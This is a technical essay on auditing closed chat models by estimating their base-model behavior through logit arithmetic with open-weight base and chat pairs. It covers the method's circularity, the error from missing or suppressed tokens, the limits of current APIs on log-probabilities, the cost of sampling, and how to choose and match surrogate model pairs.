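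The method therefore cannot detect a change peculiar to the closed model, and wrongly attributes it to pre-training. Suppose a developer trains its assistant to open with "Great question", but the open pair's post-training did not change the odds of that opening. Subtracting the borrowed shift leaves the habit in the estimated base model, so the auditor concludes that it came from pre-training. An experienced auditor might reasonably find it odd for a base model to talk like that, but that suspicion would come from knowing other base models, not from the arithmetic.

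The same comparison on the real pair can reveal changes nobody was looking for. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts a base model's logits from those of its fine-tuned version across many contexts, then ranks tokens by how often they are among the largest changes. A second variant groups the changes into clusters, each of which may reflect a different thing the model learned. If an auditor applied this procedure to a closed chat model and its reverse estimate, the ranking would describe the surrogate pair's training.

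### What still depends on the closed model

The closed model does affect the *levels*. The estimated probability that the base model hedges was 15 percent for the first closed model and half a percent for the second. Either estimate could be tested if the developer released the base model.

Changes in probability also differ between closed models, which can hide the circularity. "It depends" gained 65 percentage points in the first model and fewer than 10 in the second. "Yes" fell from 0.33 to 0.10 in the first and rose from 0.55 to 0.60 in the second. On their own, these figures would suggest that the two developers changed their models in different ways, but all of the figures come from applying the same borrowed shift in log-odds to both models.

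The choice of scale matters in ordinary measurements too. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, using questions for which they had written the model's first answer themselves. They compared individual questions in log-odds. In probabilities, the same pressure from the user appears to have less effect on questions where the model already almost never or almost always changes its answer.

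The closed model's probabilities also affect which token the estimate produces at each step, and the open pair's shift varies with the context. The rate of a behavior over whole answers can therefore change by a different amount in the closed model than in the open pair. The two rates need not follow the same curve as the strength of the shift varies. Reichherzer and colleagues point out that token log-odds change linearly with the strength, while the logarithm of a failure rate over complete outputs generally doesn't.

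A difference of this kind is information about the closed *chat* model, including what it tends to say and which contexts it gets into, but it isn't evidence that the closed developer trained for the behavior more or less than the open developer did.

### Using an open base model directly

A simpler estimator skips the subtraction and treats an open base model as if it were the closed one. The estimated change is then the closed chat log-probability minus the open base log-probability, which works out as

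estimated change = closed model's true shift + (closed base log-probability − open base log-probability)

This *base-substitution* estimate includes the closed model's entire true shift, so it can pick up a peculiar habit such as saying "Great question". But it also includes a second term, which is everything that differs between the two developers' pre-training. An auditor who sees only the sum can't tell whether an apparent habit comes from post-training or from a difference in web data.

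An auditor can measure the gap between the closed and open chat models, which equals the gap between their base models plus the gap between their post-training shifts. The reverse estimate assumes the whole gap comes from pre-training, while base substitution assumes it all comes from post-training. Where the two chat models agree, both estimators give the same answer, but it may still be wrong because a difference in pre-training can cancel a difference in post-training.

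The true value can lie outside the range between the two estimates. In the worked example, the estimates for the base probability of "It depends" were 0.15 and 0.10, but the real value was 0.46. The closed base model hedged much more than the open one, but its post-training added less hedging. These differences partly cancelled, so the two chat models looked more alike than their base models and post-training were.

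The better estimator for a given trait depends on whether developers differ more in pre-training or in post-training. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, scored 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code, with many open models. The median KL divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text between a base model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between randomly chosen models of the same type, and 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type. The distance to a base model from another family can thus be much larger than the change the auditor wants to measure.

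Their method treats KL divergence as a squared distance, which also allows a rough comparison with the reverse estimate. If the open and closed models' shifts were unrelated and each measured 0.40, the reverse estimate would be about 0.80 from the real base model. That is closer than a random substitute, at 2.2, but further than the closed chat model itself, at 0.40. The 0.40 and 2.2 figures are medians over web text, and the random pairs mix models of different sizes, so a carefully chosen substitute might be much closer than 2.2. Post-training also probably changes replies to users more than it changes the continuation of a web page. When Oyama and colleagues scored replies to prompts instead, using 552 models, the main families still formed separate groups.

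Behavioral studies don't settle the choice either. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data and tested them for 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data, which counts against substituting another developer's base model. Huang and Cai found nearly the reverse for flattery. In most of their models, the released version's own post-training shaped which questions it gave in on, and the base model predicted few of them. For a trait like that, borrowing the shift from another model is harder to justify than borrowing the base model.

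### Several pairs and the range they give

An auditor can check how far the reverse estimate depends on the choice of surrogate pair by repeating it with several pairs and reporting the spread. In the worked example, a second pair with half the first one's shift would give a base probability of 0.46 for "It depends", and a third pair whose post-training did not change the odds would give 0.80. The estimates would then range from 0.15 to 0.80.

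Post-training can shift the same measure in opposite directions in different models. Itzhak and colleagues measured the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Instruction tuning raised the score from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 but lowered it from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo. On another test, which measured the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, both scores rose, from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5 and from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo.

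Post-training can also shift behavior in opposite directions within one model family. Huang and Cai measured how much more often a model dropped its planted answer after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Starting from the same Olmo 3 7B base model, post-training lowered this difference in the Instruct version and raised it in the Think version, by about 0.15 or less in each case. An auditor would tend to conclude that the closed model's developer had made it firmer against disagreement if they borrowed the Instruct version's shift, and the opposite if they borrowed the Think version's.

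A range like this is not a confidence interval. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated random samples. The open pairs are whatever a few developers chose to release, not a random sample from a population that includes the closed model. They are often smaller models, and their developers learn from one another's papers and datasets. The closed model may have had more reinforcement learning than any of the open ones. Adding pairs can widen the range but never narrow it, whereas a confidence interval for an average normally narrows as data accumulate.

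Averaging the pairs doesn't solve the problem. The error of an averaged estimate has two parts, apart from the constant in each context:

error = (closed model's true shift − typical open shift) − (average of the chosen pairs' shifts − typical open shift)

Adding more pairs will shrink the second part if their peculiarities are independent, but it won't shrink the first. If every open developer trains for hedging and the closed one doesn't, ten pairs will all give nearly the same wrong estimate.

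The auditor can still compute proper intervals for narrower questions. Resampling the prompts shows how much a result depends on which prompts the auditor used. Huang and Cai report intervals of this kind, which they say cover variation over items but not over independent training runs. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned with three random seeds to see how much randomness in training affects the results. Neither method accounts for uncertainty from the choice of surrogate, so a reverse estimate could have a very narrow interval over thousands of prompts and still be wrong.

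### Tokens that post-training pushed close to zero

In proxy-tuning, the ratios are unreliable for tokens to which the small base model assigns very low probability. The reverse estimate divides by the open chat model's probability instead, so it is unreliable for tokens that post-training suppressed. Those may be the tokens the auditor cares about, such as insults, dangerous instructions or flat statements of opinion.

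Suppose the earlier example had a fourth possible opening, an insult. The open base model gives it a probability of 0.01, the open chat model one in ten million and the closed chat model one in a hundred thousand. The ratio of open base to open chat is 100,000, and multiplying it by the closed chat model's probability gives 1.0, more than the products for the other three openings combined. The estimated base model would therefore open with the insult 57 percent of the time. If the open chat model's probability were one in a million instead, a difference no user would notice, the estimate would fall to about 12 percent.

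Rescaling makes an overestimate for one token lower the estimates for all the others. A program can also round a very small probability from the closed model down to zero, and then the estimate is zero however large the ratio is. The auditor would conclude that the base model never produced the insult.

Errors matter less for tokens that post-training made much more likely. Lin and colleagues describe positions where the base model would rarely have picked the chat model's token. At those positions the ratio is close to zero, so the estimate is small and an error in it changes little.

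The filter that Mitchell and colleagues tried, which sets the ratio to 1 for unlikely tokens, doesn't work well in the reverse estimate. It would leave every suppressed token at about its probability in the closed chat model, which amounts to assuming that post-training never suppressed it. Without a filter, though, one bad ratio can dominate the whole distribution. An auditor could reasonably leave out unlikely tokens and say so, or report only the odds between tokens that are fairly likely under all the models.

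### Long answers

Errors in the tokens' log-probabilities add up over an answer. An error of only 0.02 per token, always in the same direction, comes to 10 over 500 tokens, which makes the estimated probability of the answer wrong by a factor of about 22,000. Errors that vary independently around zero partly cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, the typical total over 500 tokens is about 2.2, or a factor of nine. A mismatch in developers' preferences, such as one of them wanting longer answers, would repeatedly push the estimate in the same direction.

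When generating text, the two chat models may, after one unlikely token, be continuing text that neither would have written, where post-training may have shaped their behavior only by accident. Rescaling at every token is also only approximate, as it is in emulated fine-tuning, and the factors multiply across the answer's tokens when the pair comes from another developer.

An auditor who wants only the rate of some behavior could avoid generating text from the estimate. The auditor would draw many complete answers from the closed chat model and give each one a weight:

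weight = open base probability of the answer / open chat probability of the answer

The weighted share of answers that show the behavior then estimates the base model's rate. This whole-answer form of the reverse estimate needs text from the closed model but no probabilities, since the two open models do all the scoring. The assumption about the shifts is unchanged.

In practice, a handful of answers can have nearly all the weight. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, which is easy to reach over a few hundred tokens, 10,000 answers give an estimate about as precise as one unweighted answer would. The method also can't count an answer that the closed chat model never gives. Reichherzer and colleagues had this problem when they estimated how often fine-tuned models wrote insecure code by reweighting the outputs of a version altered to fail more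 often. On two targets, the altered version's failures included none of the failing programs seen in direct tests of the target. One reweighted estimate was about 1 percent of the directly measured rate, and the other was 11 times too high. The researchers had both real checkpoints, so the weights were correct.

### Chat templates that the base model never saw

All these formulas assume that the models are given the same text, but a base model may never have been trained on the markers of a chat template. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) notes that in one released base model, Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, the internal vectors for two chat markers are exactly zero because they are trained only at the instruction stage.

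According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produce gibberish. The researchers gave it plain prompts instead and kept the template for the chat version. On questions about the model's inner life, the word "philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34 percent in the chat model and below 9 percent in the base model. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and formatting.

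The formatting part can be large. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared the internal activations of three base and chat pairs, first with the template on the chat model only and then on both models. With the template on both, the number of independent directions needed to account for 95 percent of the difference fell by a factor of 3.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.0 for Gemma 2 9B. These factors come from activations and don't measure how much a shift in log-probabilities would shrink, but they are a good reason to check.

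The obvious alternative is to give both models plain text. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a method for recognizing related models from their outputs, and dropping the chat template raised its accuracy by 1 to 3 percent. Huang and Cai labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" so that base models could follow the conversation. However, a chat model may behave differently outside its usual template. In Huang and Cai's tests, results with plain labels matched results with the template less closely for several released models, including Olmo 3 7B Instruct.

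With a closed model, the auditor often can't avoid the chat template, because the product or interface adds it. The auditor can still choose whether the open base model in the surrogate pair gets a template too. If both open models get the open chat model's template, the result estimates what the closed base model would write after a set of template markers, which may be gibberish if that model never learned them. If only the open chat model gets the template and the open base model reads plain text, the result estimates the closed base model's reply to plain text. This estimate is more useful, but the borrowed shift now includes the effect of formatting, so the auditor can't attribute all of it to post-training. In both cases, the effects of any hidden instructions that the closed product adds to the prompt stay in the estimate and look like habits of the base model.

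## Getting next-token probabilities from a closed model

The reverse estimate starts from the closed chat model's next-token probabilities, which an outsider can get only through the developer's API. As of late 2026, the APIs for the most capable closed models mostly don't return them.

### What the arithmetic needs

Log-probabilities work as well as raw logits for this purpose, but the auditor needs them for every token in the vocabulary because the rescaling uses them all. Liu and colleagues assume the same access for proxy-tuning.

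The auditor also needs the closed model's next-token probabilities after any text, including a partial answer that the closed model didn't write. After the estimate produces a token, the next step requires the closed model's probabilities given that token. If an API always starts a fresh reply, the auditor can get probabilities only for the first token.

Finally, the probabilities have to be the model's values before any sampling settings alter them. In the earlier example, the closed chat model's odds of "It depends" against "Yes" were 8 to 1, and the reverse estimate put the base model's odds at 0.46. If the API had reported probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, the chat odds would have appeared to be 64 to 1 and the estimate would have been 3.7. An auditor who knows the temperature can undo its effect by multiplying the log-probabilities by it and rescaling. A top-p cutoff is worse because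 it sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, and the output doesn't show their original values.

### What the APIs offer

OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. No option on the page makes the model continue a partly written answer.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026, developers must remove the settings for log-probabilities, temperature and top-p unless they turn the model's reasoning off. They cannot do this in GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so log-probabilities are unavailable from both. An auditor should be able to get them from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which let developers turn reasoning off.

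In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. They got log-probabilities for the chosen token, but several of the models returned a server error when users requested two or more top tokens. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, suspects that OpenAI alters the reported values, for example to hide special tokens. This is speculation, but an auditor can check for large alterations by comparing the reported probabilities with how often each token appears in repeated samples.

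Anthropic used to let developers write the start of Claude's answer, which would have let an auditor put any text before the next token. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, from 2025, the developer's text ends with "it would be green because" and Claude finishes the sentence. But according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the API returns an error if a developer tries this with Claude Fable 5.1, and developers cannot turn off the model's reasoning. Anthropic's list of baseline settings for the model doesn't include log-probabilities. The API also rejects any temperature or top-p other than the default, according to LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many developers' models.

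In July 2025, Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. About a year later, the newer models no longer returned them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, and a reply confirmed that Gemini 3 models intentionally omit log-probabilities. Google's *GenerationConfig*, a reference page for the older interface, still listed the log-probability fields in March 2026, so an auditor should test a field before relying on it. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the API also ignores custom temperatures for that model and returns an error if a request ends with a model turn.

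| Model | Log-probabilities | Continuing a partial answer | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No documented option | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off | Up to 20 tokens | No documented option | Adjustable |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None listed | Error | Default only |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Error | Custom values ignored |

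None of these models provides everything the token-by-token reverse estimate needs. Even the three OpenAI models in the second row return only a partial list of tokens, and only for the model's own replies.

### Steering GPT-3.5 with five tokens

Liu and colleagues faced similar limits when they used proxy-tuning to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of events after September 2021, when its training data reportedly ended. The API returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens and always began a new reply, so they could steer just one token per question.

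They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where one token is enough. Their test set, RealtimeQA, had 3,531 questions from news sites, dated between June 2022 and December 2023. To make the expert, they retrieved ten news articles for each question and continued training Llama 2 7B on them. The original Llama 2 7B was the anti-expert. For each of the letters A, B, C and D, they added the expert's score to GPT-3.5's score and subtracted the anti-expert's, then took the letter with the highest total. They left out the 1.8 percent of questions for which none of the four letters was among GPT-3.5's top five tokens.

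Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, a statistically significant gain. It came from small models that were much worse at the task than GPT-3.5, scoring 28.4 percent before the extra training and 37.2 percent after it. The gain is also a best case, because the researchers picked articles that matched the test questions to save computing power. They acknowledge that a realistic expert would learn from a general collection of recent web pages.

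The experiment shows that logit arithmetic can work through a very restricted API. It isn't evidence for the reverse estimate, because it added newer knowledge rather than recovering a base model. Nobody can repeat it on the same model, because OpenAI scheduled that version of GPT-3.5 for shutdown in September 2024.

### Missing tokens

A list of 20 tokens may be a poor basis for subtraction even if it covers nearly all of the chat model's probability, because it is likely to omit tokens that post-training suppressed. Subtraction would have raised those tokens the most.

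Suppose a reply can open in four ways and the API returns only the top three.

| Opening | Closed chat | Open base / open chat | Product | Estimated base, all four | Estimated base, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| No | 0.07 | 3.75 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Never | 0.03 | 10.00 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0 |

The list covers 97 percent of the chat model's probability. The missing opening, "Never", is nonetheless the most likely one in the full estimate. Without it, the auditor would conclude that the base model never gave that answer, and would overestimate each of the others by about half. In general,

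estimate from the list = full estimate / (1 − m)

where m is the share of the full estimate that belongs to the missing tokens, here 0.34. The auditor can work out how much chat probability is missing by subtracting the listed probabilities from 1, but m also depends on which tokens it belongs to. If the missing 3 percent included a token whose ratio was 100,000, like the insult in the earlier example, m could be close to 1.

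One partial remedy is to treat all the unlisted tokens as a single outcome, "other". Its probability in the closed chat model is one minus the sum of the listed probabilities, and the auditor can add up the same unlisted tokens' probabilities in each of the two open models. This gives the right answer in the example because "other" contains only one token. When "other" contains many tokens, the remedy works only if the closed chat model divides this probability among them in roughly the same proportions as the open chat model.

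The safest option is to compare only tokens on the list. The odds between two listed tokens don't depend on the missing ones, because the rescaling factor cancels:

estimated base odds = closed chat odds × (open base odds / open chat odds)

In the table, the estimated odds of "No" against "Yes" are 1.3 in both columns. An auditor can make use of this by asking for a single letter or a Yes or No, as Liu and colleagues did. But such questions cover only part of what a chat model does, and a base model may hardly ever answer in the required format.

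### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models add a further problem because they write a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI and Anthropic return this reasoning in encrypted form, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes Gemini's "thought signatures" as encrypted representations of the model's internal reasoning. The auditor can pass the encrypted text back to the closed model in a later request but can't read it or give it to the open pair.

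If a developer did return log-probabilities for the visible answer, they would therefore depend on text that the auditor cannot see. The probability of an answer given only the prompt is an average over all the reasoning that the model might have written:

p(answer | prompt) = average over reasoning of p(answer | prompt, reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning concludes Yes 60 percent of the time, and the model then answers Yes with probability 0.99 in those cases and 0.01 in the rest. The overall probability of Yes is about 0.60, but any single request would show either 0.99 or 0.01. The model has usually reached its conclusion before the visible answer begins, so the visible probabilities mostly reflect how reliably it repeats that conclusion.

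The auditor has to treat the open pair in a comparable way. If the open chat model also reasons, the auditor can run it many times and average the answer's probability over the different chains of reasoning. The auditor should average the probabilities and not their logarithms, since averaging the logarithms would give 0.16 instead of 0.60 in this example. The open base model usually answers directly, so the measured shift includes the effect of reasoning before answering along with everything else post-training did. If the closed model relies on its reasoning more or less than the open one does, the difference adds error to the estimate.

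If the developer allows it, the auditor can avoid this by turning the reasoning off, but the model may behave differently in that mode than in the one most people use.

### Estimating probabilities by sampling

An auditor who can't get log-probabilities can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives each answer. These counts also average over the model's hidden reasoning, because each sample has its own chain of reasoning.

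The drawback is cost. If a token has probability p and the auditor draws n independent samples, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

Solving for n gives

n = (1 − p) / (p × relative standard error²)

Estimating a probability of 1 percent with a relative standard error of 20 percent takes 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.04), or 2,475 samples. The estimate would then fall between 0.8 and 1.2 percent about two times in three. Before rescaling, the auditor multiplies the estimate by the open pair's ratio, which doesn't change the relative error.

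OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.1. Each sample with a 200-token prompt and 300 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, costs about 1.7 cents.

| True probability | Samples for a 20 percent relative standard error | Cost for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | $0.43 |
| 10% | 225 | $3.83 |
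| 1% | 2,475 | $42 |
| 0.1% | 24,975 | $425 |
| 0.001% | about 2.5 million | about $42,500 |

Sampling therefore takes few samples for common answers but impractically many for heavily suppressed ones. The insult in the earlier example had a probability of one in a hundred thousand in the closed chat model, which corresponds to the last row. If a token never appears in 2,475 samples, the auditor can conclude only that its probability is probably below about 0.12 percent, since a more common token would have had at least a 95 percent chance of appearing.

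Even estimates from repeated sampling would be unreliable if the API applied a hidden cutoff. According to one user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI's API had earlier rejected any top-p value except 0.98. At that setting, some tokens with a probability of 1 percent may never appear, no matter how many samples are drawn.

Some APIs allow an approach that needs fewer samples. OpenAI documents a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before sampling, though support varies by model. Adding 4.6 multiplies the token's odds by about 99, which raises a probability of 1 percent to 50 percent. About 100 samples would then estimate the raised odds to within 20 percent, and dividing by 99 gives the original odds. The method depends on the API applying the number exactly, and OpenAI warns that the effect varies between models. It works best for one-token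 answers, because in a longer answer the setting would also affect later tokens.

Sampling the first token also doesn't solve the problem of continuing a partial answer. Even if an API allowed users to continue one, estimating a 1 percent probability at every position of a 500-token answer would take more than 1.2 million samples.

### Working with rates of behavior

For many audits, the rate of a behavior over a set of prompts is enough. For example, the auditor can collect one answer to each of several hundred prompts and count how many answers flatter the user. With 625 answers and a rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the answers would cost around $11 at the prices above. For a rare behavior, the auditor can spread the 2,475 samples over as many prompts instead of drawing them all from one.

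The auditor can then apply the subtraction to the rates themselves. Suppose the closed chat model flatters the user in 60 percent of answers, the open chat model in 50 percent and the open base model in 20 percent. The odds are 1.5, 1 and 0.25. Post-training multiplied the open model's odds by 4, so the estimated odds for the closed base model are 1.5 / 4, or 0.375, which is a rate of 27 percent.

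This estimate is cruder than the token-by-token one. It assumes that post-training would multiply the odds of the whole behavior by the same factor in both models, which equal shifts in token log-probabilities don't guarantee. The auditor could instead reweight complete answers from the closed model, which doesn't require probabilities from it either. Hidden reasoning complicates the weights because the open chat model's probability for an answer should again be averaged over its own reasoning. The calculation is easier with an open chat model that answers without reasoning first, but that model may be a worse match for the closed one.

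### The case for publishing logits

Some researchers want developers to release token probabilities so that users can adapt closed models, a purpose that has little to do with audits. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants product descriptions in its own style. The company can write better prompts, which may not be enough, or use the developer's fine-tuning service, which requires handing over private data. With access to logits, it could adapt the model on its own.

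The Plugin method treats the closed model as if it had been trained on a slightly wrong version of the company's text. A full correction would need a table of how often each token should have been another one, but with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, that table would have some 10 billion entries. Plugin keeps only the diagonal, one correction factor per token, and trains a small language model to supply the factors in each context. At every step, it multiplies the closed model's probabilities by the small model's and rescales the result. Training changes only the small model. In tests on four text-generation datasets with three large models, Plugin outperformed the alternatives tested.

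Hiranandani and colleagues present this as a middle ground where developers keep their weights private and customers get more control. Liu and colleagues make much the same case and ask developers to share at least the output probabilities. The access they want would also remove most of the obstacles in this section if it included the probability of every token in the vocabulary after any partial answer.

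Developers have reasons to withhold these probabilities. Hiranandani and colleagues attribute the closing of commercial models to concerns about intellectual property and the high cost of development. These reasons for withholding weights also apply to logits, because a full distribution at every token carries far more information than the text and would make it cheaper for a competitor to train an imitation. Google's explanation, given in a reply in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, is that the omission is part of simplifying its newer interface so that developers get a single best answer. The worry about imitation applies mainly when anyone can buy the probabilities, and a developer could reduce it by giving them only to selected auditors.

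## Choosing an open-weight pair and matching its vocabulary

Even with full access to a closed model's probabilities, an auditor would need a surrogate pair whose post-training is close to the closed model's. The auditor also has to match the pair's vocabulary to the closed model's, because the formula subtracts scores token by token and developers often split text into tokens differently.

### What to look for in a pair

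The auditor needs a pair in which the developer made the chat model from that exact base model. The post-training should also be well documented, so that the auditor can judge whether the closed model's developer did something similar. The Olmo models are well documented because Ettinger and colleagues describe the data for every stage.

Checkpoints from intermediate stages show which stage caused a change and let an auditor subtract only the stages that the closed model probably went through. The Allen Institute released the OLMo 2 7B base model and checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared all four. They extracted the internal activity that an instruction produces, such as one to name a country's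 capital, and added it to the model when the prompt contained no instruction. Adding it worked better after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model, and better again after DPO, but the final reinforcement learning made little difference.

The pair's recipe and release date should also be close to the closed model's. A 2023 pair such as Llama 2 had none of the long reasoning training that developers now use, so subtracting its shift would leave the effects of that training in the estimated base model. Outsiders rarely know a closed model's recipe, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the company post-trained its open-weight gpt-oss models by a process similar to the one for o4-mini, a closed reasoning model. The gpt-oss vocabulary also includes all of o4-mini's.

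The gpt-oss models would be an excellent match for o4-mini if OpenAI had also released their base models. Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Meta, reworked gpt-oss-20b into a "base" version without the reasoning behavior, as described in VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base model*. His version is only an estimate of the original base model. Qwen 3 32B also has no released base model.

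### Mismatched versions

Two models with similar names may not be a true pair. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (Malíčková, 2026) tested whether a base model or a chat model is easier to retrain into a conversation partner that asks probing questions. Across 72 training runs, the median error on held-out conversations was about 1.21 for the base model and 0.93 for the chat model. But the base model was Llama 3 8B, and the chat model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from a later base model. As Malíčková acknowledges, the comparison therefore mixes changes in pre-training with the effects of post-training.

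The same mismatch would contaminate a post-training shift:

measured shift = (log p_3.1 chat − log p_3.1 base) + (log p_3.1 base − log p_3 base)

The first bracket is the post-training shift, and the second is the effect of everything Meta changed between the two base models. An auditor who subtracted the total from the closed model would subtract both. Suppose post-training multiplied the odds of a hedged answer by 10 and the newer pre-training multiplied them by 1.5. The auditor would measure a factor of 15 and estimate the closed base model's odds a third too low, even if the closed developer's post-training was identical to Meta's.

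This error is easy to avoid because Meta also released the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Chat-template markers in the training conversations also complicate Malíčková's results. Malíčková attributes the base model's higher error to having to learn these markers from scratch.

### Base models that have already seen assistant data

A true pair can still give a misleading shift if the developer included assistant-like text in the base model's training data. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, a post about the company's 400-billion-parameter open-weight model, says that most "base" releases contain some instruction data.

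The Olmo 3 documentation shows how much instruction and reasoning data mid-training can include. Of the 100 billion tokens in the mid-training mix, 5.0 billion came from Flan, an older collection of tasks written as instructions, and 1.1 billion came from the examples used for Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning. About 8.3 billion more were synthetic reasoning data, some of it from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. Together these sources made up about 14 percent of the mix.

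Ettinger and colleagues also instruction-tuned some trial checkpoints and used the results to help choose the mix, so they selected the base model partly for how well it responds to post-training. They separated the messages in the Tülu 3 conversations with blank lines instead of chat markers, so the base model could learn how an assistant answers without learning the template. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, also had instruction data in its mid-training pool, where *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan.

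Subtraction can remove only the changes made between the two checkpoints. In the earlier example, the open base model's odds of "It depends" against "Yes" were 0.2. Suppose they had been 0.1 before mid-training.

| Starting checkpoint | Open pair's odds at the start | Factor up to the chat model | Closed chat odds | Estimated closed base odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released base model | 0.2 | 17.5 | 8 | 0.46 |
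| Before mid-training | 0.1 | 35 | 8 | 0.23 |

Both estimates can be right, because the higher one is for a closed base model that has been through similar mid-training and the lower one is for the same model before mid-training. An auditor who wants to know whether hedging came from web text or from assistant data needs the lower one.

Few developers release a checkpoint from before any instruction data was added. Arcee AI did with TrueBase, taken after 10 trillion of Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens. The change from TrueBase to a chat version also includes the other 7 trillion tokens of pre-training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. TrueBase may also already write somewhat like a chat model, because the full training set contains over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, many of them rephrased by other models.

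Developers' descriptions don't always establish whether a base model was trained on instruction data. Arcee AI's page for its finished base model, *Trinity-Large-Base*, says the model comes before any instruction tuning, but lists only TrueBase as having no instruction data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) says that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super 120B Base had no post-training, but instruction data could still have been included earlier. Assistant-like text from the web can also end up in the training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cannot rule out that the Llama and Mistral base models learned from other models' output, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean.

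However, assistant-like behavior doesn't prove that a base model was trained on instruction data. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of two chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to their assistant persona. When the researchers pushed the base models' activity in that direction, the models tended to write as helpful human characters. The researchers conclude that the persona comes mainly from characters the base models had already learned, though those base models may have been trained on some assistant data too.

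The main candidates differ in how much of their training outsiders can examine. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* lists four checkpoints in its family, including a reasoning model.

| Family | Public checkpoints | Assistant data in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Base, two intermediate stages, final chat model | Flan in mid-training |
| Olmo 3 | Base, Instruct, Think | About 14 percent of mid-training |
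| Llama 3.1 | Base, Instruct | Unknown |
| Trinity Large | TrueBase, Base, Preview (chat), Thinking | None added to TrueBase |
| gpt-oss | Chat models only | No base model released |

For a recent closed reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think and Trinity Large Thinking are the more natural choices. OLMo 2 is more useful for separating the stages of post-training.

### Closed products built on a known base model

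If the developer built the closed model from a base model that outsiders can run, an auditor can measure the closed model's shift directly, without a surrogate pair. This avoids the circularity of the reverse estimate, so the auditor can detect habits peculiar to the closed model. The developer will usually have kept the base model's tokenizer, so the vocabularies will match. The API still limits what the auditor can measure, and the measured shift still includes the effects of any hidden instructions in the product.

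The auditor has to know which base model the chat model was trained from. This lineage is documented for OpenAI's early GPT-3 models, although outsiders could use the base models only through the API. Code-davinci-002 was the base model of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the original ChatGPT, according to *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct*, a 2023 blog post that tested whether odd behavior could reveal a model's ancestry.

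The test relies on a finding in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) that certain tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave strangely. When asked to repeat that string, some models reliably output "distribute" or "disperse". A likely explanation is that the string was common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but hardly appeared in GPT-3's training data. The model's internal vector for the token would then have stayed near its random starting values, and the strange response would depend on those values. A chat model inherits the vector from its base model.

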